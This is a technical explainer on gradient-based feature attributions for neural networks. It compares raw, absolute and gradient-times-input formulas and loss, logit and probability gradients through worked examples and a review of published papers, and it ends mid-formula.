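# Loss-gradient, absolute-gradient and gradient-times-input attributions: how they differ and how signs change feature rankings

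## Input attributions and the three gradient formulas

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to one input feature of a neural network to express that feature's part in a particular prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review or the columns of a table. Gradient-based methods compute the number from a derivative. Users usually sort the features by this number and treat those at the top as the ones that mattered most to the prediction. Three common formulas are the raw gradient, its absolute value, and its product with the input. They can rank the same features quite differently for the same prediction, partly because they measure different things and partly because they treat minus signs differently.

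### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes one number for each class. This number is the class score, or logit, written S_c for class c. Scores can take any value, positive or negative. Most networks with several classes turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. A network with a single output usually applies the sigmoid function instead, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is its score, p is the probability of label 1, and 1 − p is the probability of label 0.

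Training minimises the loss L, which here is always cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen label. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. Training uses the true label, but someone explaining a prediction can choose any label, and the attributions depend on that choice.

The derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, and if it is −3, the same step lowers the score by about that much. Attribution holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, whereas training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes both kinds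 of derivative, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features.

Speed is much of the appeal of gradient attributions. A more direct way to measure a feature's effect is to remove it and run the network again. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as S_c(x) − S_c(x with x_i = 0), the score on the full input minus the score with feature i set to zero. This requires a new run for each feature, or 784 runs for one small image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They note that such perturbation methods can take hours for larger images.

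Removing a feature is also harder than it sounds, because the network takes a fixed number of inputs. The experimenter has to overwrite the feature with another value, called the baseline. Zero and the dataset mean are common choices. In MNIST, zero is the background colour, so it naturally represents absence. In other data, no value represents absence so naturally. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) explain predictions about molecules, using a learned vector to represent each atom. They acknowledge that choosing a baseline for these vectors is not trivial, and use zero because it is the mean of the distribution they assume the vectors come from.

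### Ranking features and testing the ranking

A ranking lists the features in order of attribution, from most to least important. For images, people more often view the attributions as a heatmap. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) observed that a human judge tends to compare the heatmap with a prior idea of what is relevant, so a method could score well while misdescribing the network. They proposed an objective measure instead, which treats the heatmap as an ordered list of pixels and perturbs regions of the image in that order.

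In a removal test, the experimenter overwrites, say, the top 10% of the ranked features with a baseline, runs the network again and records the change in accuracy or class score. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked features should lower the accuracy or score quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should have little effect. *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* (Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues, 2022) runs the test from both ends of the ranking, overwriting as many as 782 of the 784 pixels on MNIST.

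### The three formulas and their origins

Subramanian and colleagues also set out the three formulas side by side, for a loss L and an input x:

- raw gradient: g = dL/dx
- absolute gradient: |g|
- gradient times input: g × x, feature by feature

Each formula has a counterpart in which the class score S_c replaces L. The two versions differ in sign as well as scale, because raising a label's probability lowers its loss. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for the open-source attribution library Captum, defines "Saliency" and "Input X Gradient" on the model's output, so a reader who moves between the library and a paper on loss gradients needs to check which quantity is differentiated.

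The signed version is the oldest of the three in this line of work, and it began outside deep learning. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses two opposite sign conventions. For a classifier with two classes, it takes the gradient of the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that this probability would rise if the feature increased, and a negative entry means that it would fall. The absolute value gives the amount of influence. For several classes, the paper differentiates the probability that the label is *not* the predicted one, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely.

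It also contains a ranking by signed gradients. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model, not a neural network) to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They represented each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, then ranked the substructures by their average signed gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to be toxic ranked near the top. Five substructures known to make compounds less toxic had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would average if they filled the last five places. This agreement with known chemistry is reassuring about the gradients. It also shows that features at the bottom of a signed ranking can have a strong influence in the other direction, so a low rank does not mean that a feature is unimportant.

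In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to large image classifiers and dropped the sign. They aimed to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a class. For a linear model, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image, they took the magnitude of each weight in w to define the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. They therefore used the absolute gradient, which is large for the pixels that need to change the least to affect the score the most.

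They differentiated the score rather than the softmax probability because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. In a companion experiment that generated images to maximise a class, they explain that an optimiser can raise one class's probability by lowering the other scores. Akita and colleagues also prefer the score, but their reason is that the sigmoid function shrinks the gradient. Their attributions got worse when they differentiated after the sigmoid.

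Gradient times input came from *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves the heatmaps. It described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input goes to zero. It too worked with the linear term before the final sigmoid or softmax. The follow-up, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), adds that the product is often preferable to the gradient alone because it uses the sign and strength of the input, and that it implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. Both papers introduce a rival method, DeepLIFT, and include gradient times input mainly to show that DeepLIFT does better. In the 2016 paper's genetic task, a sequence was positive only if it contained two particular DNA patterns.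 DeepLIFT found both patterns, and gradient times input missed one.

Unlike these originals, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) differentiated the loss in an early paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They ran a film review through a network that classifies it as positive or negative, then computed the loss as if the opposite of the network's prediction were the true label, which produces the greatest loss. They ranked the sentences by the absolute size of the resulting derivative. In their set-up, the derivative for a word is the dot product of a gradient with the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Their method therefore amounts to gradient times input with an absolute value applied, two years before the 2016 paper.

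They tested the ranking by keeping the highest-ranked sentences and discarding the rest, the reverse of a removal test. A separate classifier, trained on whole reviews, was 83.04% accurate on full reviews, 82.84% on the highest-ranked fifth of their sentences, and 73.20% on a random fifth. The highest-ranked sentences clearly carry the sentiment. But the classifier was a different and simpler model than the original network, so the figures are weaker evidence about what that network relied on.

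### A four-feature example

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences between the formulas easier to follow. Take a logistic model, which is a linear score followed by a sigmoid, with four features and one output. Its weights are (2, −3, 0.5, −1), its bias (a constant that it adds to the score) is −1, and the input is (1, 1, 5, −1.5). The score is

s = 2·1 − 3·1 + 0.5·5 − 1·(−1.5) − 1 = 2

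The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.881 for label 1, and the loss for label 1 is −log 0.881 = 0.127. In this model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input equals the weights, (2, −3, 0.5, −1), at every input. In a deep network the gradient generally changes from one input to the next, so an attribution applies to a single prediction.

### Three meanings of importance

"Which feature is most important?" is an ambiguous question, and a good part of the disagreement between the formulas comes from the ambiguity.

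The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and its absolute value measures that sensitivity without regard to direction. By absolute value, the second feature ranks first in the four-feature model, with a weight of −3. Both measures describe how the output would change if a feature changed. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars, where sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" but leaves open the more basic question of what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same limitation in a regression experiment. For three features with linear effects, the plain gradient gave a relevance of about one in case after case, which describes the slope fairly but does not distinguish one case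 from another. The paper concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for measuring the effects of features on an individual prediction.

Someone may instead want to know whether a feature supports or opposes the label being explained. Removing a supporting feature lowers the label's probability, and removing an opposing feature raises it. The absolute gradient cannot separate the two, so Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Samek and colleagues point out that the signed gradient gives the direction in which changing a pixel would raise or lower the prediction, but does not directly show whether the region is evidence for or against the class. In the example, the fourth feature has a negative weight, so increasing it would lower the score, but its present value is also negative, so it currently pushes the score up. Akita and colleagues needed to distinguish supporting from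 opposing features when they explained predictions of how well compounds dissolve in water, because some chemical groups help and others hinder. They switched from the size of the gradient to the product of gradient and input, and the signs mostly agreed with textbook chemistry.

Finally, one may want to know how much the output would change if the feature were absent. Ancona and colleagues use a toy model of two investments to show how much this can differ from sensitivity. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, so an extra dollar adds $1.05 in the first investment and $10 in the second. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000, evidently a slip given the total). The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by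 contribution, even though the model is linear. Simonyan and colleagues, who took it as easy to see that the size of the weights defines importance in a linear model, are right only if importance means sensitivity.

Ancona and colleagues call scores that measure sensitivity "local" and scores that measure an effect relative to a baseline "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same division and argues that evaluators should compare the two kinds separately. A removal test that compares the raw gradient with gradient times input goes against this sensible advice, because only gradient times input is meant to estimate the effect of removing a feature.

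In nonlinear networks, gradient-times-input can be zero for a feature even when removing that feature changes the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At an input on the flat part, the gradient is zero, and so is its product with the input, although the output differs from the output at the baseline. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues gives a similar example with two inputs, both equal to 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero changes it. The measured effect of removing a feature therefore depends on which other features the experimenter removes at the same time.

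## Differentiating the loss instead of the class score

For a network with one output, differentiating the loss instead of the score changes only the sign or scale of the attributions. With several classes, it can also change which features rank highest, because the loss depends on the scores of all the classes.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Take the loss for a chosen label c. Writing out the softmax gives

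L = −log P_c = −S_c + log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The first term contributes −dS_c/dx_i to the derivative with respect to feature x_i. In the second term, the chain rule multiplies each class's gradient by exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j), which is that class's probability. If y_k is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for every other class, the two terms combine into

dL/dx_i = Σ_k (P_k − y_k) · dS_k/dx_i

The chosen label's factor, P_c − 1, is negative, and every other class's factor is positive. Increasing a feature therefore lowers the loss if it raises the chosen label's score or lowers the scores of the other classes.

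A sigmoid is a softmax over two classes in which the second score is fixed at zero. With one output, the formula reduces to

dL/dx_i = (p − y) · ds/dx_i

where y is the label, 1 or 0. In the four-feature model, p is 0.881 and the gradient of the score is (2, −3, 0.5, −1). For label 1, the factor is 0.881 − 1 = −0.119 and the loss gradient is (−0.238, +0.358, −0.060, +0.119). For label 0, the factor is +0.881 and the loss gradient is (+1.762, −2.642, +0.440, −0.881). Every sign turns round and every number is 7.4 times as large, although the model and the input are the same. The order by absolute value does not change.

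### Loss, probability and logit gradients

Because the loss is −log P_c, its gradient is −1/P_c times the gradient of the probability. Turned round, this is

dP_c/dx_i = −P_c · dL/dx_i

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive this relation and point out that no similar relation holds for a single logit. P_c is positive and the same for every feature of an input, so sorting features by the probability gradient gives exactly the reverse of sorting them by the loss gradient, with any number of classes. Sorting by absolute value gives the same order for both.

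The relation also explains why their heatmaps looked the same, with few exceptions, when they differentiated log P_c, which is the loss with its sign changed, instead of P_c. One of their methods, Grad-CAM, weights the activation maps of a layer inside the network by their gradients, and a common factor of P_c cannot alter such a heatmap once it has been rescaled for display. In the example they illustrate, the choice made a visible difference only for a method that adds up gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the image. P_c changes along that series, so it is no longer a common factor.

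The same reasoning applies to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether attribution methods for text classifiers gave the top ranks to artificial tokens planted to determine the label. The paper treats logit and probability gradients as separate variants and lists the choice between them among the details that may significantly affect a method's performance. But it writes the probability as the sigmoid of a single output, so the probability gradient is p(1 − p) times the logit gradient for every token. The choice therefore should not affect rankings by the plain gradient or by gradient times input. It can affect integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several inputs.

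With a softmax over several classes, the logit does come apart from the other two. Suppose a network gives logits of (2, 1, 0) to three classes, of which the first is the true one. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Feature A has gradients of (1, 3, 0) on the three logits, so increasing it raises the true class's logit but raises the second class's logit three times as fast. Its loss gradient is

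0.665·1 + 0.245·3 + 0.090·0 − 1 = +0.40

Feature B has gradients of (0.9, −1, 0), and the same calculation gives −0.55.

| Feature | Gradient of the true class's logit | Gradient of the loss | Gradient of the true class's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.40 | −0.27 |
| B | +0.9 | −0.55 | +0.36 |

A ranks first by absolute logit gradient, but B ranks first by absolute loss gradient. The direction of A's effect also differs between the two functions. Raising A by 0.1 increases the true class's logit from 2 to 2.1 but lowers its probability from 0.665 to 0.636.

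### Weak positive contributors

Yi Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature like A a "weak positive contributor". They define it by the feature's whole contribution and not by a derivative. Let ξ_k be the contribution of the feature to the logit of class k, meaning the logit with the feature present minus the logit with it absent. The feature is a weak positive contributor to class c if

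1 < exp(ξ_c) < E_{k≠c}[exp(ξ_k)]

The left-hand inequality means that the feature raises the logit of class c. The expression on the right is an average over the other classes, weighted by each class's probability when the feature is absent, given that the label is not c. When both inequalities hold, the feature lowers the probability of class c even though it raises the logit.

Suppose, for example, that A contributes a total of (1, 3, 0) to the three logits, which would be (1, −2, 0) without it. The middle term of the condition is exp(1), or about 2.7. The other two classes have weights of 0.119 and 0.881, so the average on the right is 0.119·exp(3) + 0.881·exp(0), or about 3.3. The condition holds, and removing A raises the probability of the true class from 0.665 to 0.705.

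The condition is simpler for gradients. The logit gradient for class c must be positive but smaller than the average of the other classes' logit gradients, weighted by their current probabilities. For A, that average is 2.19 and the true class's gradient is 1.

Cai and colleagues introduce the idea to explain why some heatmaps have negative patches on the object the network has recognised. Their definition uses the feature's true contribution, which an attribution method can only estimate, so a negative score on the object does not by itself show that the method has failed. They raise this because such features distort tests that remove features and retrain the network.

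### Confident predictions and shrinking gradients

The loss gradient can also be written as a comparison between the chosen class and each of its rivals:

dL/dx_i = −Σ_{k≠c} P_k · (dS_c/dx_i − dS_k/dx_i)

Huaiguang Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, where the heatmap for a softmax probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps. The weights in the formula above add up to 1 − P_c, so as the network becomes certain of class c, they all go to zero, and so does the gradient. In one of Cai's examples, an image classifier identifies an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability heatmap does not pick out the animal, but the logit heatmap does.

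In the four-feature model, if the input changed so that the score rose from 2 to 7, p would rise from 0.881 to 0.999. The loss gradient for label 1 would become about 130 times smaller, although the weights would be the same. The loss gradient for an improbable label does not shrink in this way, because 1 − P_c is close to one. Denil and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by computing the loss for the opposite of the predicted label.

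Within a single example, all features share the factor 1 − P_c, so it should not affect their order. But very small gradients are still unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that noise, for instance from the randomness of training, can easily swamp the loss gradient of a confident prediction. Rounding is also a problem because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ from 1. At that confidence, P_c − 1 comes out as exactly zero and the chosen class drops out of the sum.

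Comparisons between examples are affected much more. A feature with a loss gradient of 0.3 in one image and 0.003 in another may be equally influential in both, if the network was less sure of the first image. Examples that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence dominate an average of absolute loss gradients over a dataset. Such an average may be useful for studying errors, but it is a poor summary of how the network usually makes predictions. Dividing each example's attributions by their total absolute value before averaging cancels the factor they share.

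Averaging signed loss gradients can give every feature a score of zero, even when the model relies on some of them heavily. If a logistic model is fitted to its minimum training loss with no penalty on the bias, p − y averages exactly zero over the training set. Each example's loss gradient is p − y times the same weights, so with the true labels, the average loss gradient is zero for every feature, however large its weight. The same model's average logit gradient equals the weights.

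### Choosing the label

Using the true label instead of the predicted label changes the attributions only when the network is wrong. With one output, switching labels reverses the signs and changes the scale, as in the four-feature model. With several classes, it can also change the ranking by absolute value. If the second class in the three-class example were the true one, the loss gradients would be −1.60 for A and +1.35 for B, so A would rank first instead of B.

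Huaiguang Cai argues for explaining the predicted label. Users want to understand mistakes as well as successes, and in practice they often have only the prediction. Using the true label in an evaluation also mixes up the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the network. In his example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the tail instead of the whole body, which suggests that a resemblance in the tail caused the error. A heatmap for "tiger shark" would instead show which parts of the image supported the correct label.

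He accepts that using the true label is reasonable when a network is consistently accurate and the aim is to find the evidence for the right answer. The true label may well also be useful for debugging, which he does not discuss. Training reduces the loss computed with the true label, so on a misclassified example the gradient of that loss shows which changes to the input would make the error smaller or larger. Lerma and Lucas avoid the choice by considering only correctly classified examples, which separates prediction errors from explanation errors but leaves the misclassified examples unexplained.

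### Choosing between the logit and the softmax

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because it leaves out the other classes' scores. The three-class example shows the drawback of ignoring them. Huaiguang Cai finds that, for a picture containing a cat and a dog, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer dog, while the heatmap based on the probability does not. Whether the other scores should count depends on the question. The probability or the loss is the right choice for explaining what favors a class over the others, while using the logit is at least an attempt to explain what supports the class on its own.

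Srinivas and Fleuret's main objection is that a single logit may have no meaning of its own. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged at every input, because every exponential in the softmax gains the same factor exp(g(x)), which cancels. But each logit gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. In the three-class example, a g with a slope of −3 along feature A would change A's logit gradients from (1, 3, 0) to (−2, 0, −3). The gradient for the true class would go from +1 to −2, while A's loss gradient would stay at +0.40.

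*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to a working image classifier. The added term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM heatmaps that should locate a soccer ball are badly distorted when computed from the logits but unchanged when computed from the softmax outputs. The altered network has the same loss as the original, so minimizing the loss does not favor either one. Lerma and Lucas add that, even without tampering, two training runs could in principle produce networks that classify alike but have very different logit gradients.

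These demonstrations show what can happen, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves remark that the logit gradients of ordinary networks are highly structured and look explanatory. They hypothesise that the logits also act as a model of the data. If exp(S_c) is read as an unnormalised probability density for images of class c, the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class, rather than what separates the class from other classes.

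They tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with an extra term that brings this implicit density closer to the data, and another with a penalty on the size of its logit gradients. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels for an ordinary network, overwrote those pixels and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Both networks' gradients did better on this test than the ordinary network's own, which casts doubt on using logit gradients to explain a particular network. It is less clear that the density is the reason, since the simple penalty also worked, and smoother gradients might be enough. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible, and otherwise to use networks trained in one of these two ways.

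Loss gradients can also be manipulated. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the loss, which barely changes the loss but can greatly change its gradient. This objection is weaker than the one against logits because it slightly alters the network's outputs, whereas adding g to the logits leaves every probability unchanged.

The remaining practical argument for the logit is that its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident, as the softmax gradient does. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the softmax output, but they allow that Grad-CAM and similar methods may do better with logits for this reason. Huaiguang Cai, who describes the choice as still debated, proposes differentiating the sum S_c + log P_c. The gradient of this sum is the logit gradient minus the loss gradient, which gives +0.60 for A and +1.45 for B. It does not vanish when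 the prediction is confident, and it partly accounts for the rival classes. But because the sum contains a bare logit, adding g would change its gradient just as it changes the logit gradient.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) gives some evidence of how much the choice matters in real networks. It ranks pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit, then compares networks retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked ones. An appendix repeats the test with loss gradients on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, with the same pattern of results. For ordinary networks, when less than about 30% of the pixels were kept, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. For networks trained to resist adversarial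 perturbations (small changes designed to cause errors), the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful.

So switching to the loss does not fix the absolute gradient's failure in ordinary networks. But the experiment cannot show that the loss and the class score rank the pixels alike. Two different orders could produce similar accuracies after retraining, and Shah and colleagues do not report how closely the orders agree. The test is also insensitive to shrinkage, because it ranks the pixels within each image separately.

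### Papers that leave the function unclear

Readers often cannot tell from a method's name which function it differentiates. Grad-CAM was defined on logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use softmax outputs. In their appendix, Shah and colleagues describe the function only as a loss, "e.g., cross-entropy", and do not say which label they used. The choice of label can change the ranking when an image is misclassified.

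The word "loss" can mislead as well. In *GRAINS* (2025), Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues use attributions to find the tokens that push a language model towards good or bad answers. They differentiate what they call a "preference-based loss":

f(x) = log P(preferred answer) − log P(dispreferred answer)

This function increases with the model's preference for the good answer, so its sign is the opposite of a loss that training would minimise. A positive attribution therefore marks a token that favours the good answer, and a reader who assumed the usual meaning of "loss" would mistake helpful tokens for harmful ones. The paper's removal experiment on two language models confirms the direction, since removing the most negative tokens strengthened the preference for the good answer and removing the most positive ones weakened it.

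If each answer is a single token, the two log-probabilities in f have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so f is the difference between two logits. Adding the same g to every logit leaves f unchanged, and the gradient of f does not have the factor 1 − P_c that shrinks the loss gradient. For longer answers the cancellation is incomplete, because the later tokens of the two answers follow different text and so have different denominators.

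## What the sign and the size of a gradient say

The sign of a loss gradient shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the loss, and the size shows how fast the loss changes. A feature with a gradient of −5 affects the loss more per unit of change than one with a gradient of +1, but sorting signed values from highest to lowest ranks it below the other because the sort mixes direction with strength.

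### Signed and absolute order in the four-feature model

The table ranks the features of the four-feature model by their loss gradients for label 1.

| Feature | Value | Loss gradient | Rank by signed value | Rank by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.238 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.358 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.060 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +0.119 | 2 | 3 |

The absolute order is 2, 1, 4, 3, but the signed order is 2, 4, 3, 1. Feature 1 has the second-strongest effect on the loss but comes last in the signed order because its effect is negative. An experimenter who assumed the last feature was the least important and set it to zero would see the probability of label 1 fall from 0.881 to 0.5. Sorting from lowest to highest has the same problem, because it puts feature 2, which has the strongest effect, last. When gradients have both signs, the features with strong effects are at the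 two ends of the signed order, and those that barely affect the loss are in the middle.

The sign of a loss gradient does not show whether a feature supports or opposes a label. It describes the effect of increasing the feature from its present value, whereas removal moves the feature to a baseline that may lie above or below that value. Feature 4 has a positive loss gradient but supports label 1. Its weight and value are both negative, so setting it to zero lowers the probability of label 1 to 0.622. Feature 1 also supports label 1, but its loss gradient is negative.

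The gradient's sign can depend on how a feature is recorded. Suppose feature 4 is the number of minutes a train is late, so that −1.5 means a minute and a half early. If the feature were minutes early instead, its value would be +1.5, its weight would be +1 and the gradient would change sign, but every prediction would stay the same. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value cancels this effect, because both change sign.

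### Absolute gradients and units

Taking the absolute value moves feature 1 up to second place and the least sensitive feature to the bottom. This is the right ranking for finding which features need to change least to alter the prediction.

Taking the absolute value of a gradient removes the direction of the feature's effect. Two features can have equal attributions even though increasing one would improve the prediction and increasing the other would worsen it. Someone who plans to change the input needs to know the direction for each feature.

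The absolute gradient also depends on units. If feature 3 is a length of 5 centimetres, recording it as 0.5 decimetres multiplies its weight by ten, from 0.5 to 5. The model makes the same predictions, but feature 3 moves from last place to first. Pixels share a scale, so this matters less for images than for a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures. Dividing each column by its standard deviation puts the features on a common scale, but the ranking then depends on how widely each feature varies in the chosen dataset.

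In the original units, feature 3 has the smallest absolute gradient even though it adds 2.5 to the score, more than any other feature. Similarly, the larger investment ranked second by sensitivity in the toy model of Ancona and colleagues. In deep networks, an important feature can have a small gradient for other reasons too.

### Saturation in trained networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for such failures in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They differentiated the softmax probability of the predicted class and scored each pixel by summing the absolute gradients of its colour channels. In a photograph that the network classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938, most of the highlighted pixels lay to the left of or above the camera.

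The network might have been using those areas, or the gradient might have been a poor measure of importance. To find out which, they blacked out parts of the image above and to the left of the camera. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they recomputed the gradients on the altered image, most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera.

So the prediction did not rely on the areas they removed. The gradients could still be correct as derivatives, because a network can respond to tiny changes in a background pixel without needing the background to recognise the camera. One photograph cannot show how common the problem is, but they report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

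They blame saturation, the flattening of the network's output near the input. For thirty random photographs, they multiplied every pixel by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the predicted class levelled off in all thirty, and in most of them at only about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the outputs of intermediate layers flattened as well, so the softmax is not the only cause. The effect also appeared when the network's predictions were less confident.

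In the camera example, the gradients were much larger in the darker versions of the image, where they fell mainly on the camera. Near full brightness, they became tiny and shifted towards the background. Most of the rise in the probability had already happened by then, so the gradient at the actual image reflected only the small changes that remained. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features saturate after the network has learned those features well. If so, an accurate network may be especially likely to have small gradients for the features it relies on most.

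A language model gave a similar result. It predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more" with a probability of 0.53. The plain gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, smaller in size than the scores of "shareholders" and "claimed". Integrated gradients, the method they proposed as a remedy, gave "more" 0.66, by far the highest score of the four words. The integrated-gradients result fits English usage much better, but they did not remove "more" to check that the model depended on it.

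They also compared the two methods on larger samples. In a test on 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in small steps lowered the probability more when the ranking came from integrated gradients. In another test, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside a human-drawn box around the object in 82 of 100 images. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that blacked-out images are unnatural and that a network may legitimately use the context outside a box. Integrated gradients also takes account of each pixel's distance from black, so its advantage may not come entirely from avoiding saturation.

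Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, dispute the assumption that a feature must be important if the network's output is sensitive to it. They found in experiments that gradients do not necessarily identify the features that deserve credit for a prediction. This finding is consistent with gradients working well in some networks, such as the adversarially trained ones that Shah and colleagues tested.

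*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no method that scores only input features can satisfy both its local and its global definition of importance. It therefore scores the network's internal units as well. Anyone who wants a single list of features still has to choose between sensitivity and contribution.

### Noise and negative gradients

Small ripples in the function can also produce large gradients. Suppose that, as a feature changes, one part of the output rises and falls once with an amplitude of 1, and another rises and falls 100 times with an amplitude of 0.01. Both have the same maximum slope, although the ripple cannot change the output by more than about 0.02. The absolute gradient can therefore give a trivial ripple as much weight as a broad trend.

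This is one reason gradient heatmaps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as typically noisy and proposes averaging the gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. *Saliency strikes back* (2024) finds that high-frequency artefacts often contaminate the gradient, and filters them out.

Other methods discard negative gradients. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) reports that negative gradients, which in theory should correspond to negative contributions, degrade the maps in practice, and that masking them during the backward pass removes much of the noise. The cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful, since *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) cites earlier evidence that suppressing negative contributions in this way can make the map largely independent of what the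 network learned in training.

### The case for squared gradients

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) makes a mathematical case for squaring the gradient. Squaring a single gradient doesn't change the ranking of features by absolute value, because a larger absolute value always has a larger square. Squaring matters for methods that average gradients over several versions of an input, because positive and negative gradients can otherwise cancel.

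Suppose a feature is at its ideal value, so moving it up or down lowers the score equally. SmoothGrad adds noise in both directions, and the positive gradients on one side cancel the negative ones on the other, so the feature's average gradient is zero even though the score depends on it. Its average squared gradient is still positive.

The paper's main result about signs concerns integrated gradients before multiplication by the input. This version averages the gradient along part of the straight line from the input to the baseline, and the perturbation scale, σ, sets how much of the line the average covers. Proposition 2 states that the sign of the average can depend on σ.

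A function with one feature is enough to show how. Let f(u) = cos(2πu), with the input at u = 0.8 and the baseline at 0. The average gradient over any stretch is the change in f across the stretch divided by its length. With σ = 0.25, the stretch runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and the average is

(0.309 − (−0.809)) / 0.2 = +5.6

With σ = 1, it covers the whole line from 0 to 0.8, and the average is

(0.309 − 1) / 0.8 = −0.86

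The proof likewise considers a single pixel and assumes that the output varies with it as a wave of one frequency. The wider framework assumes that the network responds linearly to the distribution of perturbed inputs, which the paper calls a strong assumption. These simplifications do little harm to the proposition, since one example is enough to show that a sign *can* change, but the proof does not show how often signs change in a real network.

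Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a negative sign does not necessarily reflect a negative contribution. Feature 4 supports that conclusion for an ordinary gradient, but their argument for it is less convincing. In their proof, they treat the pixel's contribution as positive because the wave has a positive coefficient in its Fourier transform (its decomposition into frequencies), but a wave with a positive coefficient falls as often as it rises. The sign is ambiguous only when the comparison is unspecified. In the cosine example, f rises between 0.6 and 0.8 but is lower at 0.8 than at 0, so both signs are correct for their respective comparisons.

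The practical objection to signed averages is stronger. An attribution that changes continuously from positive to negative as σ grows must pass through zero, and near that point the feature will misleadingly look unimportant. Positive and negative results from different values of σ can also cancel when combined.

Squares do not remove the dependence on scale, however. The same paper shows that SmoothGrad with squared gradients can reverse the order of two pixels when the amount of noise changes. In its simplified model, a pixel that acts at frequency ω has an attribution proportional to

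ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

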